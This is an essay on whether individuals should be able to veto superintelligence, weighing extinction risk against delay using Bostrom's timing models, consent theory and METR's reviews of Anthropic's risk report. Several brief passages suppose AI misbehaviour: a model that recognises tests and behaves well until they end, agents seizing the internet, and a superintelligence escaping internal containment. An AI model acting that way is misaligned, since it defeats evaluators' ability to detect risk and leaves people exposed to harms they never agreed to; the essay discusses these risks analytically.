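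METR, which independently evaluates AI models, reviewed that judgement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

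If a model is safe only because it is weak, its safety is no reassurance about stronger models, and models may soon improve faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The company's report covers existing models, while the alarming estimates concern AI that nobody has built yet, so a low risk now is compatible with a high risk later. The risk of extinction would have been a poor reason to veto the models of July 2026. It is a better reason to veto superintelligence, although that case depends on a forecast.

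Häggström thinks developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before they release it, but he doubts that their tests can show this. No company can try every situation a model will meet. A model that recognised a test could also behave well until the test was over, so the results are reliable only if the model is already trustworthy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report said the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". The German court that considered the Large Hadron Collider required scientists to practically rule out apocalyptic harm, and no developer of superintelligence could meet that standard today.

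### Do other people endanger the developers?

Drivers can excuse the risk they impose on others partly because other drivers impose a similar risk on them. Developers lack this excuse, though they may feel they have it because they and their children would die with everyone else. Someone who shuts his eyes on the motorway also endangers himself, but the other drivers have not imposed a comparable risk on him.

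Developers do impose this risk on each other. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all racing towards superintelligence, each company endangers the staff of the other two in much the same way as those two endanger its own. They resemble the drivers in Fried's pool, who exchange normal risks of death. Everyone else is more like the child in Nozick's objection, who is killed by a car but has never driven one.

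More than a billion people now use AI, and their subscriptions help pay for the next model. This makes users small contributors to a danger they also face, but it doesn't make the risk mutual. If a user's subscription endangers anyone, it endangers people who have never used a chatbot as much as it endangers Altman. Users also don't agree to superintelligence by asking a chatbot to improve a letter, just as Wong's miner doesn't agree to geoengineering by taking a dangerous job.

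A more serious argument for reciprocity draws on risks other than AI. Citizens of nuclear-armed countries support governments that could start a nuclear war, and people in rich countries add to global warming. Even before the rise of AI, Aaronson thought that dangers like these made the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century much higher than 2 per cent. A developer could therefore say that the rest of us already expose him to a danger as great as the one he creates.

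He would be right about some people at most. The labourer in Niger has no nuclear weapons and has contributed almost nothing to global warming, so she owes the developer no tolerance in return. Even where people do impose risks on each other, the exchange does not leave both sides better off in the way that an exchange of driving risks does. A world with nuclear weapons and dangerous AI is worse for everybody than a world with nuclear weapons alone, unless AI reduces the older dangers. Aaronson thinks it might, and considers AI at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in destroying it. But if Aaronson is right, the developer's defence is that he is helping people, and it no longer matters whether they endanger him.

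### Who is imposing the risk?

In this argument, a few developers are also to blame for the danger, but many other people help them. Analysts expected American spending on AI facilities and equipment to exceed $600 billion in 2026. Some of that money ultimately belongs to ordinary savers whose pension funds hold technology shares. Governments could slow the work, but the Trump administration has tried to scrap most of American states' AI rules.

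Russell believes that the chief executives of the main companies would all like to stop, but that none of them can do it alone because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its boss. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable".

Sharing the blame does not weaken the complaint of the people at risk. A gunman who plays Russian roulette on his neighbour has no better excuse if a friend lent him the revolver and a policeman chose not to stop him, and the neighbour has a complaint against all three.

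But a company can argue that it adds little to a danger that would exist without it. Suppose four companies are racing, the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, and it would fall only to 9 per cent if any one of them gave up. Each can claim to add just one percentage point, which leaves six of the ten points that no company takes responsibility for. Each polluter in McCarthy's river could make the same excuse, that the water would be poisonous anyway. A veto over superintelligence therefore makes sense only if it applies to every company in the race. A veto against one company would ruin that company and leave the objector almost as exposed as before.

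It might even leave her worse off. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply by Amodei to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Amodei argues that a careful developer can raise standards across the industry, and far more effectively if its own models are among the best. As evidence he cites expensive decisions such as strict safeguards against biological weapons. Calvin lists evidence against this, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and Anthropic's decision to abandon its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable.

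Amodei has also asked for a general slowdown. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports his warning that large groups of AI agents, acting outside anyone's control, might seize the internet within six months. His call for a slowdown is hard to reconcile with the claim that the passage is inevitable. If companies and governments can agree to slow down, then their current speed, and the risk that comes with it, is partly their choice.

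### Insurance against losing out to AI

Superintelligence might leave people alive but much poorer, and money could compensate them for that loss, unlike extinction. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models when people would block AI to avoid such a loss. Andrew Chen of the US Federal Reserve Board specified the model and had AI agents write most of the paper.

The model uses a single household to represent ordinary investors. In Chen's worked example, the household receives 70 per cent of total consumption, and the owners of private AI companies receive the rest. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a singularity, a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by half. If that happens, the household has a 70 per cent chance of taking over the owners' share, which would more than double its consumption. It has a 30 per cent chance of seeing its own share halved, which would leave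 it a quarter poorer. The household can veto AI development, but enforcing the veto permanently reduces its consumption by 1 per cent.

The household would gain a lot on average but still uses the veto, because Chen assumes it is very averse to risk. At the level of risk aversion he chooses, losing a quarter of its consumption would hurt it about 12 times as much as any gain, however large, could help it.

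A household that would otherwise veto AI development would let it continue if it could insure itself by owning a suitable stake in the private AI companies. The household would then become 50 per cent richer whichever way the singularity went. But founders rarely sell their shares to the public, and some of the companies that will profit do not exist yet.

A government could replace the missing insurance with a tax. Chen also considers a singularity that multiplies total consumption by ten but cuts the household's share to a twentieth of what it was, so that without help the household's consumption would halve. If the government taxed the AI owners at 30 per cent and gave the proceeds to the household, the household would have three and a half times its original consumption, even if waste used up more than a quarter of the money.

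The household in effect has a weaker veto, since its refusal lasts only until someone guarantees it against loss. Some people who now want to stop AI may feel the same way, and a binding guarantee against loss would answer part of their objection. It would also help developers show that they were offering everyone a fair share of the benefits, as Hansson's test requires.

The result covers displacement, meaning the loss of income to AI and its owners, but not extinction. In his preface, Chen warns that the proposition about vetoes is incorrect as written because he forgot to have extinction removed from that part of the model. The proposition holds once extinction is left out. The formula for the household's welfare gives every level of consumption a negative score, while the paper gives extinction a score of zero. Taken literally, this means the household prefers extinction to any level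 of consumption, however high.

No tax or insurance policy could compensate anyone after extinction, so a household that refuses any risk it cannot insure against would presumably refuse this one. But one household represents everybody in the model, so no one disagrees. The household's veto is a decision by the public as a whole, and is little help in deciding whether one frightened or stubborn person should be able to stop everybody else.

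### Why Häggström rejects a veto

Häggström judges the current risk of extinction from AI to be well into double-digit percentages and calls what the companies are doing unacceptable, but he does not think each person should have a veto. He thinks individual vetoes would lead to the familiar stalemate, which would have halted the technological progress that has made the world richer. Any weaker rule would allow decisions that affect some people who had not agreed, so he concludes that informed consent is unsuitable for decisions on this scale.

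He asks for democratic consent instead. That would require elections centred on the risks of AI, and voters who understood those risks. He thinks the companies would need this consent even if nobody were going to die, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

His objection works against a veto over every large project. The argument for a veto over superintelligence is much narrower. It covers only a risk of extinction, which nobody can escape or repair, so it would not have given anyone a veto over railways or electricity.

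In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson discusses the complaint that nobody gave OpenAI the right to release its language models. He replies that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press or the car, and asks what right anyone has to take the models away now. This is a fair defence of chatbots but a poor defence of superintelligence, because the printing press could not have wiped out humanity by accident, and companies could stop trying to build something far more powerful without taking away the chatbots people already have.

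Aaronson is more persuasive about the harm that refusals can do. Campaigners in the 1970s and 1980s were certain that they were saving the world from nuclear power. He believes they made reactors slow and expensive to build, which increased the use of fossil fuels and so helped to cause the climate crisis. A veto over superintelligence would give every person on Earth, including those who are sincerely wrong about the danger, more power than those campaigners had. It could also harm people who are already ill, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

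Democratic consent would be less vulnerable to one person's mistake, but Häggström does not explain whose votes would count. An election in the United States could at most give the companies permission from Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the people at risk. People who lose a vote normally have a reason to accept the result, because they can campaign to reverse it next time. But if the majority accepts a risk of extinction and the gamble fails, the minority dies without getting that chance. So majority rule has less authority here than it has over taxes or schools, even if that is not enough to give each voter a veto.

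### How much risk would people accept?

Anyone who rejects a veto needs another way to decide how much risk is tolerable. In 2023 Aaronson proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", named after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge. It is the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as they have answers. He said his own might be as high as 2 per cent. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, that would mean 160 million expected deaths.

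Some readers took the 2 per cent to be his estimate of the danger, so he wrote a second post to distinguish the risk he would accept from the risk he thought there was. He did also think there was about a 2 per cent chance that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction, and he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". But the two numbers can easily differ. Someone who accepts a risk of 2 per cent and believes the Anthropic researcher's figure of more than 10 per cent ought to want the companies to stop.

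Aaronson was describing his own attitude, and other people's Faust parameters will differ, so the limit on acceptable risk depends on how a society combines them. If developers decide alone, their parameters apply to everybody. Under majority rule, the limit is the median parameter. If each person has a veto, the limit is the lowest parameter of anyone alive, which is certainly zero. But a limit of zero would rule out even crossing the street, which carries some minute risk of global catastrophe. The defender of a veto therefore needs a minimum risk below which nobody may object, and this brings back the problem of thresholds that Nozick could not solve.

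Häggström has a further worry about using 2 per cent as a limit. If Altman may take that risk with GPT-5, he can presumably take it again with GPT-6 and GPT-7, and other companies may do the same with their models. Suppose that each release has a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction and that the releases are independent. Humanity's chance of surviving them all is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each release:

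| Releases | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98 per cent |
| 10 | 82 per cent |
| 35 | 49 per cent |

By the thirty-fifth release, extinction is more likely than survival. To keep the total risk across all 35 releases to 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700.

Real releases are probably not independent. If the companies all use similar methods and those methods are sound, the thirty-fifth model may be as safe as the first. In the extreme case, where either every model is safe or the first one kills everyone, 35 releases are no riskier than one. But each generation is more capable than the last. METR's reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because capability was limited, so the later releases could be much more dangerous than the early ones.

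The accumulation of risk also matters for consent. Someone who agrees once to a 2 per cent risk has not agreed to a 51 per cent risk, even if each step towards it looks exactly like the one they accepted. A single company cannot keep the total within that person's limit by being careful, because its rivals add to the same total.

### What would people be refusing?

Häggström's main example of a risky act is releasing a model, which is easy to identify. But an AI could be dangerous without being released. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has an internal model, known as Model 2, that it has no plans to release, so a veto over releases would not apply to it. According to Calvin's list, Claude already leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI development tasks. A company could obey a ban on releasing superintelligence while using increasingly powerful models internally to design their successors.

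People could try to refuse earlier, by vetoing research. Most of this research is no more dangerous than Harvard's balloon. It includes the work of thousands of academics, some of whom are looking for ways to control AI, and many of the same methods are useful in medicine and weather forecasting. If anyone could forbid research because it might one day contribute to superintelligence, ordinary scientific work would stop. The case for the veto would then lose one of its main premises, that refusing superintelligence leaves everyone else free to carry on.

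A veto over training is easier to defend. Training is the step that creates a dangerous model, and only a few companies can do it at the largest scale. If they stopped, everyone else would keep the AI they have now.

Developers do not know exactly what a training run will produce, which makes a veto hard to apply. Häggström notes that people have kept discovering new abilities in leading models for many months after release. Someone who vetoed a run might therefore be preventing a catastrophe or only a small improvement to a chatbot. A right to veto any run that might conceivably lead to superintelligence would let her block a great deal of harmless work, but if she had to wait until it was clear what the run had produced, the model would already exist.

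A weaker veto would handle this uncertainty better. Her refusal could stand until the developer showed that a particular run was very unlikely to produce a model that nobody could control. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Häggström wants, and once the developer had met the condition, she could not keep refusing out of stubbornness or to get money. But somebody other than the developer would have to judge the evidence, and outside reviewers are not yet independent enough to do this. When Jurkovic and colleagues assessed Anthropic's risk report, they worked only from the company's own document, and Anthropic had the right to block publication of their assessment. It did not use that right, and METR expects different terms in future.

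## Delaying superintelligence: what waiting would cost people alive today

A veto over superintelligence might save everyone's life, but it might also leave people to die of diseases that superintelligence would have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs these dangers and argues that people alive today might do well to accept a large risk of human extinction. His argument surprised some of his admirers because he has spent much of his career warning about extinction.

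Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone will eventually die without it as well. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, not to someone playing Russian roulette, who could refuse to play and walk away unharmed. A bypass operation might kill the patient at once, but without it she will probably die within months, and if it works she gains many healthy years. She can wait for a better surgeon, but each week brings some chance of a fatal heart attack.

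The comparison fits some people much better than others, because the patient has months to live and the average person alive today has about 40 years.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, in which only effects on people who exist now or will exist regardless of what we choose matter. Extinction is then bad because eight billion people die early, and the loss of all later generations doesn't count. He says he would not defend this view as the whole of ethics, but thinks its implications are worth exploring.

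### Where the figure of 97 per cent comes from

Bostrom's simplest model offers only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people of that age in rich countries have about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, and someone who faced the same chance every year would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

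(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

The general version allows for differences in how good life is as well as how long it lasts. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life before and after. Launching immediately is then better than never launching when

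x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

In the simple case, m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1,400 and the two qualities are equal, so the limit is again 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, so that the average person had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom has since said that it would be misleading to take the model to mean that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and people care about other things too. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. He therefore adds three refinements.

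The first is a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, which makes a year of life a century from now count about a twentieth as much as a year now. The second makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life today. The third is risk aversion, so doubling the amount of life a person gets raises its value by only about two thirds. The table adds them one at a time. Its last column assumes that the risk starts at 50 per cent and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The waiting times in the lower three rows come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the other figures follow from its formulas.

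| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never launching | Best time to wait before launching |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97 per cent | 9.4 years |
| With 3 per cent discounting | 44 per cent | 11.3 years |
| With life twice as good afterwards | 72 per cent | 6.7 years |
| With risk aversion | 61 per cent | 8.4 years |

Discounting alone cuts the limit by more than half, because most of the benefit lies centuries away. A person who cares mainly about the next few decades should therefore take the 97 per cent figure much less seriously than someone who wants to live for a millennium. But every figure in the middle column is still far above the 10 per cent that many people would consider outrageous.

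### When does waiting stop being worth it?

The waiting times come from a second model, in which the launch can happen at any date. Suppose that the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. If only years of life count, the best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The idea behind it is simple. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die during that year. Waiting makes sense until another year of research would save no more people than die in the meantime. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, that point comes when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. One more year would cut it by about two percentage points, but in that year the model also loses about 2 per cent of people who would have survived the launch.

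Very fast and very slow progress in safety research both favour an early launch, since very fast progress soon removes most of the risk and very slow progress brings little benefit from waiting. A long delay is best when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly. With a starting risk of 80 per cent, progress of 1 per cent a year and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the best wait is 76 years.

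In Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile only until the risk falls to 19 per cent, partly because the model overstates how quickly people die. It represents 40 remaining years of life as a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, so 2.5 per cent of the population dies annually. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people. The true rate is lower because most deaths come in old age and most people are not yet old. With the true rate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 6 per cent. People alive today will die at a faster rate as they age, so the right threshold for a delay of several decades is between 6 and 19 per cent. For a decision about whether to wait one more year, 6 per cent is the better guide.

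On the same numbers, a 0.76 per cent chance of extinction would kill 62 million people on average, as many as die in a year. A year's delay would therefore prevent more deaths among people alive today than it causes if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to 9.2. This assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death, which makes the harm from delay as large as possible. The result is the same if cures take ten years to reach patients after the launch, because a year's delay would still cause a year's deaths, but a decade later.

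The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a cruder version of this argument in October 2023. In a manifesto quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that such preventable deaths were "a form of murder". The next day a writer at Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could end. Bostrom includes those lives in his models, and he doesn't call delay murder. People who would die during a delay may have a weaker claim than people whom a launch would kill, depending on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. Bostrom's calculation leaves out that question.

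### Hurry first and pause later?

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have built a superintelligence. Until then, they can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work. Afterward, they can test the superintelligence itself and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

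On these assumptions, the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the model, it is sometimes best to speed development up. In one case where the technology would normally take five years to arrive, the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

The length of the pause can depend on test results. In another model, the developers do not know how dangerous their system is, and they learn by testing it as they make it safer. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This is similar to a weaker veto that stands until a developer has produced good evidence, except that nobody but the developers can stop a launch. The tests in the model are poor at telling moderate dangers apart. A system with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe passes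 each test 90 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent chance passes 80 per cent of the time.

A late pause is useful only if a superintelligence is fairly safe while it stays inside the company. Bostrom's models assume this, since they put all the danger at the moment of launch. The assumption is doubtful because companies already use their AI systems internally to help design the next ones, and a system clever enough to be worth studying might also be clever enough to escape.

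*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) instead separates the danger of running the current model from the danger of training a stronger one. What researchers learn early can protect every later model, and a late pause cannot undo risks already taken. Pausing later is better only if safety research becomes productive enough by then to make up for these disadvantages.

In Gan's main scenario, 18 months of development at full speed carry a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. That chance can fall to 8 per cent if the company puts all its computing power into safety research before developing stronger models, with no stage more than a year late. Even if only a tenth of such catastrophes killed everyone, this would cut the risk of extinction by almost seven percentage points, compared with 0.76 points lost to the delay. But the 75 per cent is a judgement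 by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the danger, and the case for a year's delay depends much more on that rate than on the number of people who die each day.

### Nine years left or fifty-five

Averages hide a conflict between people's interests. Suppose that success would add 20 years to everyone's life. An old woman with 9 years left would then have 29, so launching raises her life expectancy if the risk is below 1 − 9/29, or about 69 per cent. A young man with 55 years left would have 75, so launching raises his life expectancy only if the risk is below 1 − 55/75, or about 27 per cent.

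At a 40 per cent risk, launching would raise the woman's life expectancy from 9 years to 17.4 and lower the young man's from 55 to 45. A planner who added their years together would narrowly decide against launching, because the total would drop from 64 to 62.4. With two such women and one such man, the total would rise from 73 to 79.8 and the planner would launch. The young man would lose ten expected years in both cases, so adding a second woman would not weaken his objection.

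The conflict between the old woman and the young man nearly disappears if success means 1,400 years of life, because she gains at any risk below 99 per cent and he gains at any risk below 96 per cent. The old and the young therefore have more reason to disagree if they expect modest medical progress from superintelligence than if they expect near-immortality.

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and many of them would not live to see a safer one. He adds that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch sooner still. He also finds that people in poor countries can expect fewer remaining years on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

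Bostrom thinks the view that someone who has reached 70 has had a full life and loses little by dying confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. Most of them wanted to go on living even in poor health.

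His claim about the poor is weaker, because it assumes that they would receive the treatments. Suppose the labourer in Niger has 40 years left and only a 1 in 10 chance of getting a treatment that adds 20 years. Success would give her 42 years on average, so launching would improve her prospects only if the risk of extinction were below about 5 per cent. If she were certain to get the treatment, the threshold would be 33 per cent. Who would share in the benefits matters more to her than the launch date, but Bostrom leaves most questions about this outside his paper.

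People's interests may also differ from their wishes. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch might still want to wait for the sake of her grandchildren. Bostrom replies that young people love their parents and grandparents too, and thinks the two effects roughly cancel out.

### How a pause could go wrong

Even when waiting comes out best in a model, no government can simply choose when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, developers might move to countries with weaker rules or continue in secret. If a pause exempted national security, the work might pass to the armed forces, with less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Countries that signed an agreement might cheat, or fight over accusations of cheating.

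A pause could also fail to make AI safer. A badly written law might add paperwork without reducing the danger. If computer chips and methods kept improving while large projects were paused, progress might be explosive once they resumed. During the pause, people would remain exposed to other dangers, such as new biological weapons, that more advanced AI might have helped prevent.

Other items on the list are political. People who called for a pause too early might lose credibility before they needed it. Campaigns could turn violent, or lead companies to unite against the campaigners and sideline their own safety researchers. Enforcing a long pause might require a surveillance system that stayed in place after it was no longer needed.

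Finally, a temporary pause could become permanent. Bostrom imagines that the people in charge are never very old or very sick, so waiting a few more decades suits them. When those decades have passed, younger people are in charge and have the same reason to wait. An individual veto would make this much more likely, since somebody would always want to wait.

These dangers cannot all occur together, since a pause that fails because everyone cheats will not also end advanced AI for ever. Bostrom does not estimate how likely each one is, and he accepts that calls for a pause could do some good, for example by attracting money to safety research. Most of the dangers listed are arguments against careless pauses, and he is fairly favourable to one kind of pause, in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when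 a rival catches up, though the lead is currently only a few months.

He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", because it leaves out future generations and nobody controls the timing. He offers his advice to hurry and then pause as a summary for readers who insist on a practical lesson.

### Deaths that come together

The simple model judges a danger by the average share of living people who would die. It therefore treats a 97 per cent chance of everyone dying as equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people. Critics have used this equivalence to argue against the model. Suppose someone offered to kill 97 of every 100 people, chosen at random, and give the other three 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, but almost everybody would still think the offer monstrous.

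The gamble with extinction seems even worse, because if three people in every hundred survived, they could at least raise children and preserve some of what the others cared about. Parents who take separate flights guard against the same kind of loss.

Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. The lottery would also leave some people with vastly longer lives than others, which many would consider unfair in itself. His first point is a reasonable defence of a government that declines to interfere. It is a weaker defence of the developers, because they would be launching the system themselves rather than allowing someone else to.

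### Children who do not exist yet

Leaving out future generations changes the answer a great deal. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that the level of risk that would be best for humanity could easily be a few per cent, and argued that selfish actors who wanted to survive should accept more. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for humanity if they made extinction less likely.

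People who care even a little about their descendants would accept a longer wait. In the first row of the table, people who care only about their own years wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 19 per cent. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait almost 20 years under the same model, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent.

Bostrom defends his narrower focus on people alive today partly by observing that governments spend far more on living citizens than on people of the distant future. Critics answer that governments plan for the safe storage of nuclear waste over centuries. They add that, by his reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on a chance of immortality if they had been able to.

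A model that counts only the years that people alive today would live is less flawed in an argument about vetoes than it appears, because only living people can refuse anything. But they can also refuse on behalf of their descendants, and the model leaves out that reason.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

The claim that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence assumes that nothing else will greatly extend human life. Ordinary medical research might do so, perhaps with the help of narrower AI systems that pose no danger of extinction. Bostrom agrees that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most of them could expect to still be alive. Fifty years of extra safety research would then lead to no more deaths than a delay of less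 than ten years does now.

Critics complain that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the progress of safety research in detail. This omission may make waiting look worse than it is. Bostrom replies that research on ageing has been slow so far and that AI may speed it up before superintelligence arrives, which he takes as another reason to pause late. But the prospect of faster research is equally a reason to use existing AI for medicine while building nothing more dangerous. That would give the old woman some of what she hopes for without exposing the young man to a 40 per cent risk.

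### Would people agree to the operation?

Decker's essay *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a blunter version of Bostrom's argument. Decker describes extinction as "the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen" and thinks that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since they already risk their lives for smaller pleasures. But a climber, like Wong's miner, may accept a danger for herself that she would refuse for everyone else.

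In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, by contrast, thinks most ordinary people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. He notes that in Bostrom's models, launching immediately is sometimes the best choice even at a risk of 95 per cent. This result requires extreme assumptions, such as that waiting would not make the launch safer and that distant years of life count as much as near ones, but he would reject the bargain even then. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more cause to hurry than a student, yet he calls the case for racing ahead abhorrent.

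Neither Bostrom nor Häggström offers a survey of what people want. If Häggström is right about that, a defender of Bostrom could say that people misunderstand their own interests. Häggström replies that this is paternalism, and that he won't accept it when it means a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone.

His main complaint is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He still does not ask for everyone's agreement, but this time he specifies that the developers need that of a solid majority of the world's population, which is a much more demanding condition than an American election. If success added only 20 years, a majority voting in its own interest would probably reject a 40 per cent risk and outvote the old woman, because someone with the average 40 years left gains only if the risk is below 33 per cent.

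Häggström also distrusts Bostrom's disclaimer, because he suspects that policymakers and company leaders will remember the conclusion and forget the assumptions. He worries in particular about the conclusion's effect on Amodei. A memorable comparison with surgery may well reach more people than a warning about its limits. That is a reason to repeat the warning, but it does not make the calculation wrong.

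In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader made a related objection, that the comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's own wishes and gives the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the risks can still help her make it. He added that one can study how different choices would affect people without settling who ought to choose.

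That answer works when patients can be treated separately. A doctor can operate on the old woman, for whom a 40 per cent risk is worth taking, and send the young man home because for him it isn't. Developers of superintelligence can't make separate decisions for the two of them, because building it would expose both to the risk.

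## What follows if supporters and opponents both hold vetoes

The conflict between the old woman and the young man is easier to examine on a smaller scale. Imagine a hospital ward where ten patients share one life-support machine, so a surgeon must operate on all of them or none. Maria and one other patient will die within a month without the operation. Tom and the other seven have a mild form of the illness, which will clear up by itself. There is a 10 per cent chance that the operation will kill everyone on the ward. If it succeeds, Maria can expect to live another 40 years, as Tom can even without the operation. Maria asks for the operation and Tom refuses it.

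Tom seems to have a veto over the operation, because patients may refuse operations. But Maria refuses to go without it, because waiting will kill her. If her refusal has the same force as his, they hold opposed vetoes. The herder and the labourer would be in the same position if each had a veto over geoengineering policy.

### Why the default decides

The problem can be set out in five steps.

1. The surgeon must either operate or wait.
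2. An option is permissible only if everyone it affects agrees to it.
3. Tom does not agree to the operation.
4. Maria does not agree to waiting.
5. So neither option is permissible.

The same reasoning applies if the options are developing superintelligence and waiting. This is worse than the ordinary stalemate problem because people who block each other's cars and coal fires can still all do nothing, whereas here somebody has vetoed that too.

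The rule can guide the surgeon again if it names a default, the option that stands unless everyone agrees to another. If the default is waiting, Tom gets his way and Maria's veto has no effect, while Maria gets her way if the default is the operation.

Suppose each of the ten patients is 90 per cent likely to want the operation, and they decide independently. If waiting is the default, the surgeon operates only if all ten want him to, and the chance of that is 35 per cent. If the operation is the default, he cancels it only if all ten want to wait, and the chance of that is 1 in 10 billion. With eight billion people instead of ten, the default is practically certain to stand, whichever option it is.

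Bruenig (2013), in *Adventures in consensus*, describes this happening at an Occupy protest camp that made decisions by unanimous consent. Somebody proposed a ban on smoking, and the smokers blocked it. But the camp had never agreed to allow smoking either, and other people would have blocked a proposal to allow it. Bruenig concludes that a group cannot decide by consensus without a theory of the default.

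The default also determines who has to pay whom. If the ward waits unless everyone agrees to operate, Maria has to pay Tom for his consent. If it operates unless everyone agrees to wait, Tom has to pay Maria for hers, but she has little use for money because she has a month to live.

A group can avoid naming a default by taking a simple majority vote, which treats both options alike. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, call this property neutrality and observe that rules without it have a built-in ranking, often favouring the status quo. Suppose five people need a two-thirds majority to change a policy. If three want the change and two do not, the policy stays. If all five then switch sides, the policy still stays, though only two now want the change. On the ward, a simple majority would probably choose to wait, by eight votes to two, but Maria and Tom would each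 have one vote and no veto. With only two options, a group cannot both give every member a veto and treat the options equally.

### Rae's attack on unanimity

The best-known defence of unanimity comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they argue that if reaching decisions took no time, effort or money, a rational person would always want to require everyone's agreement, because nobody could then use a collective decision to harm anyone else.

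The political scientist Rae (1975) replied in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that universal consent is logically unattainable. A government that does nothing has also chosen a policy, and people who suffer under that policy have not agreed to it. Requiring unanimity therefore favours whoever is comfortable with things as they are. In Rae's example, a man can keep his twenty-seventh fur coat while someone else's sick child goes hungry, because nothing can change without his agreement.

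Rae also found that theorists who all appealed to consent chose different defaults. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell wanted to require near-unanimity to continue public spending as well as to increase it, so his default was to spend nothing. Rae reads the American politician John C. Calhoun as wanting a way to block new policies and also to undo existing ones, such as the tariffs South Carolina hated.

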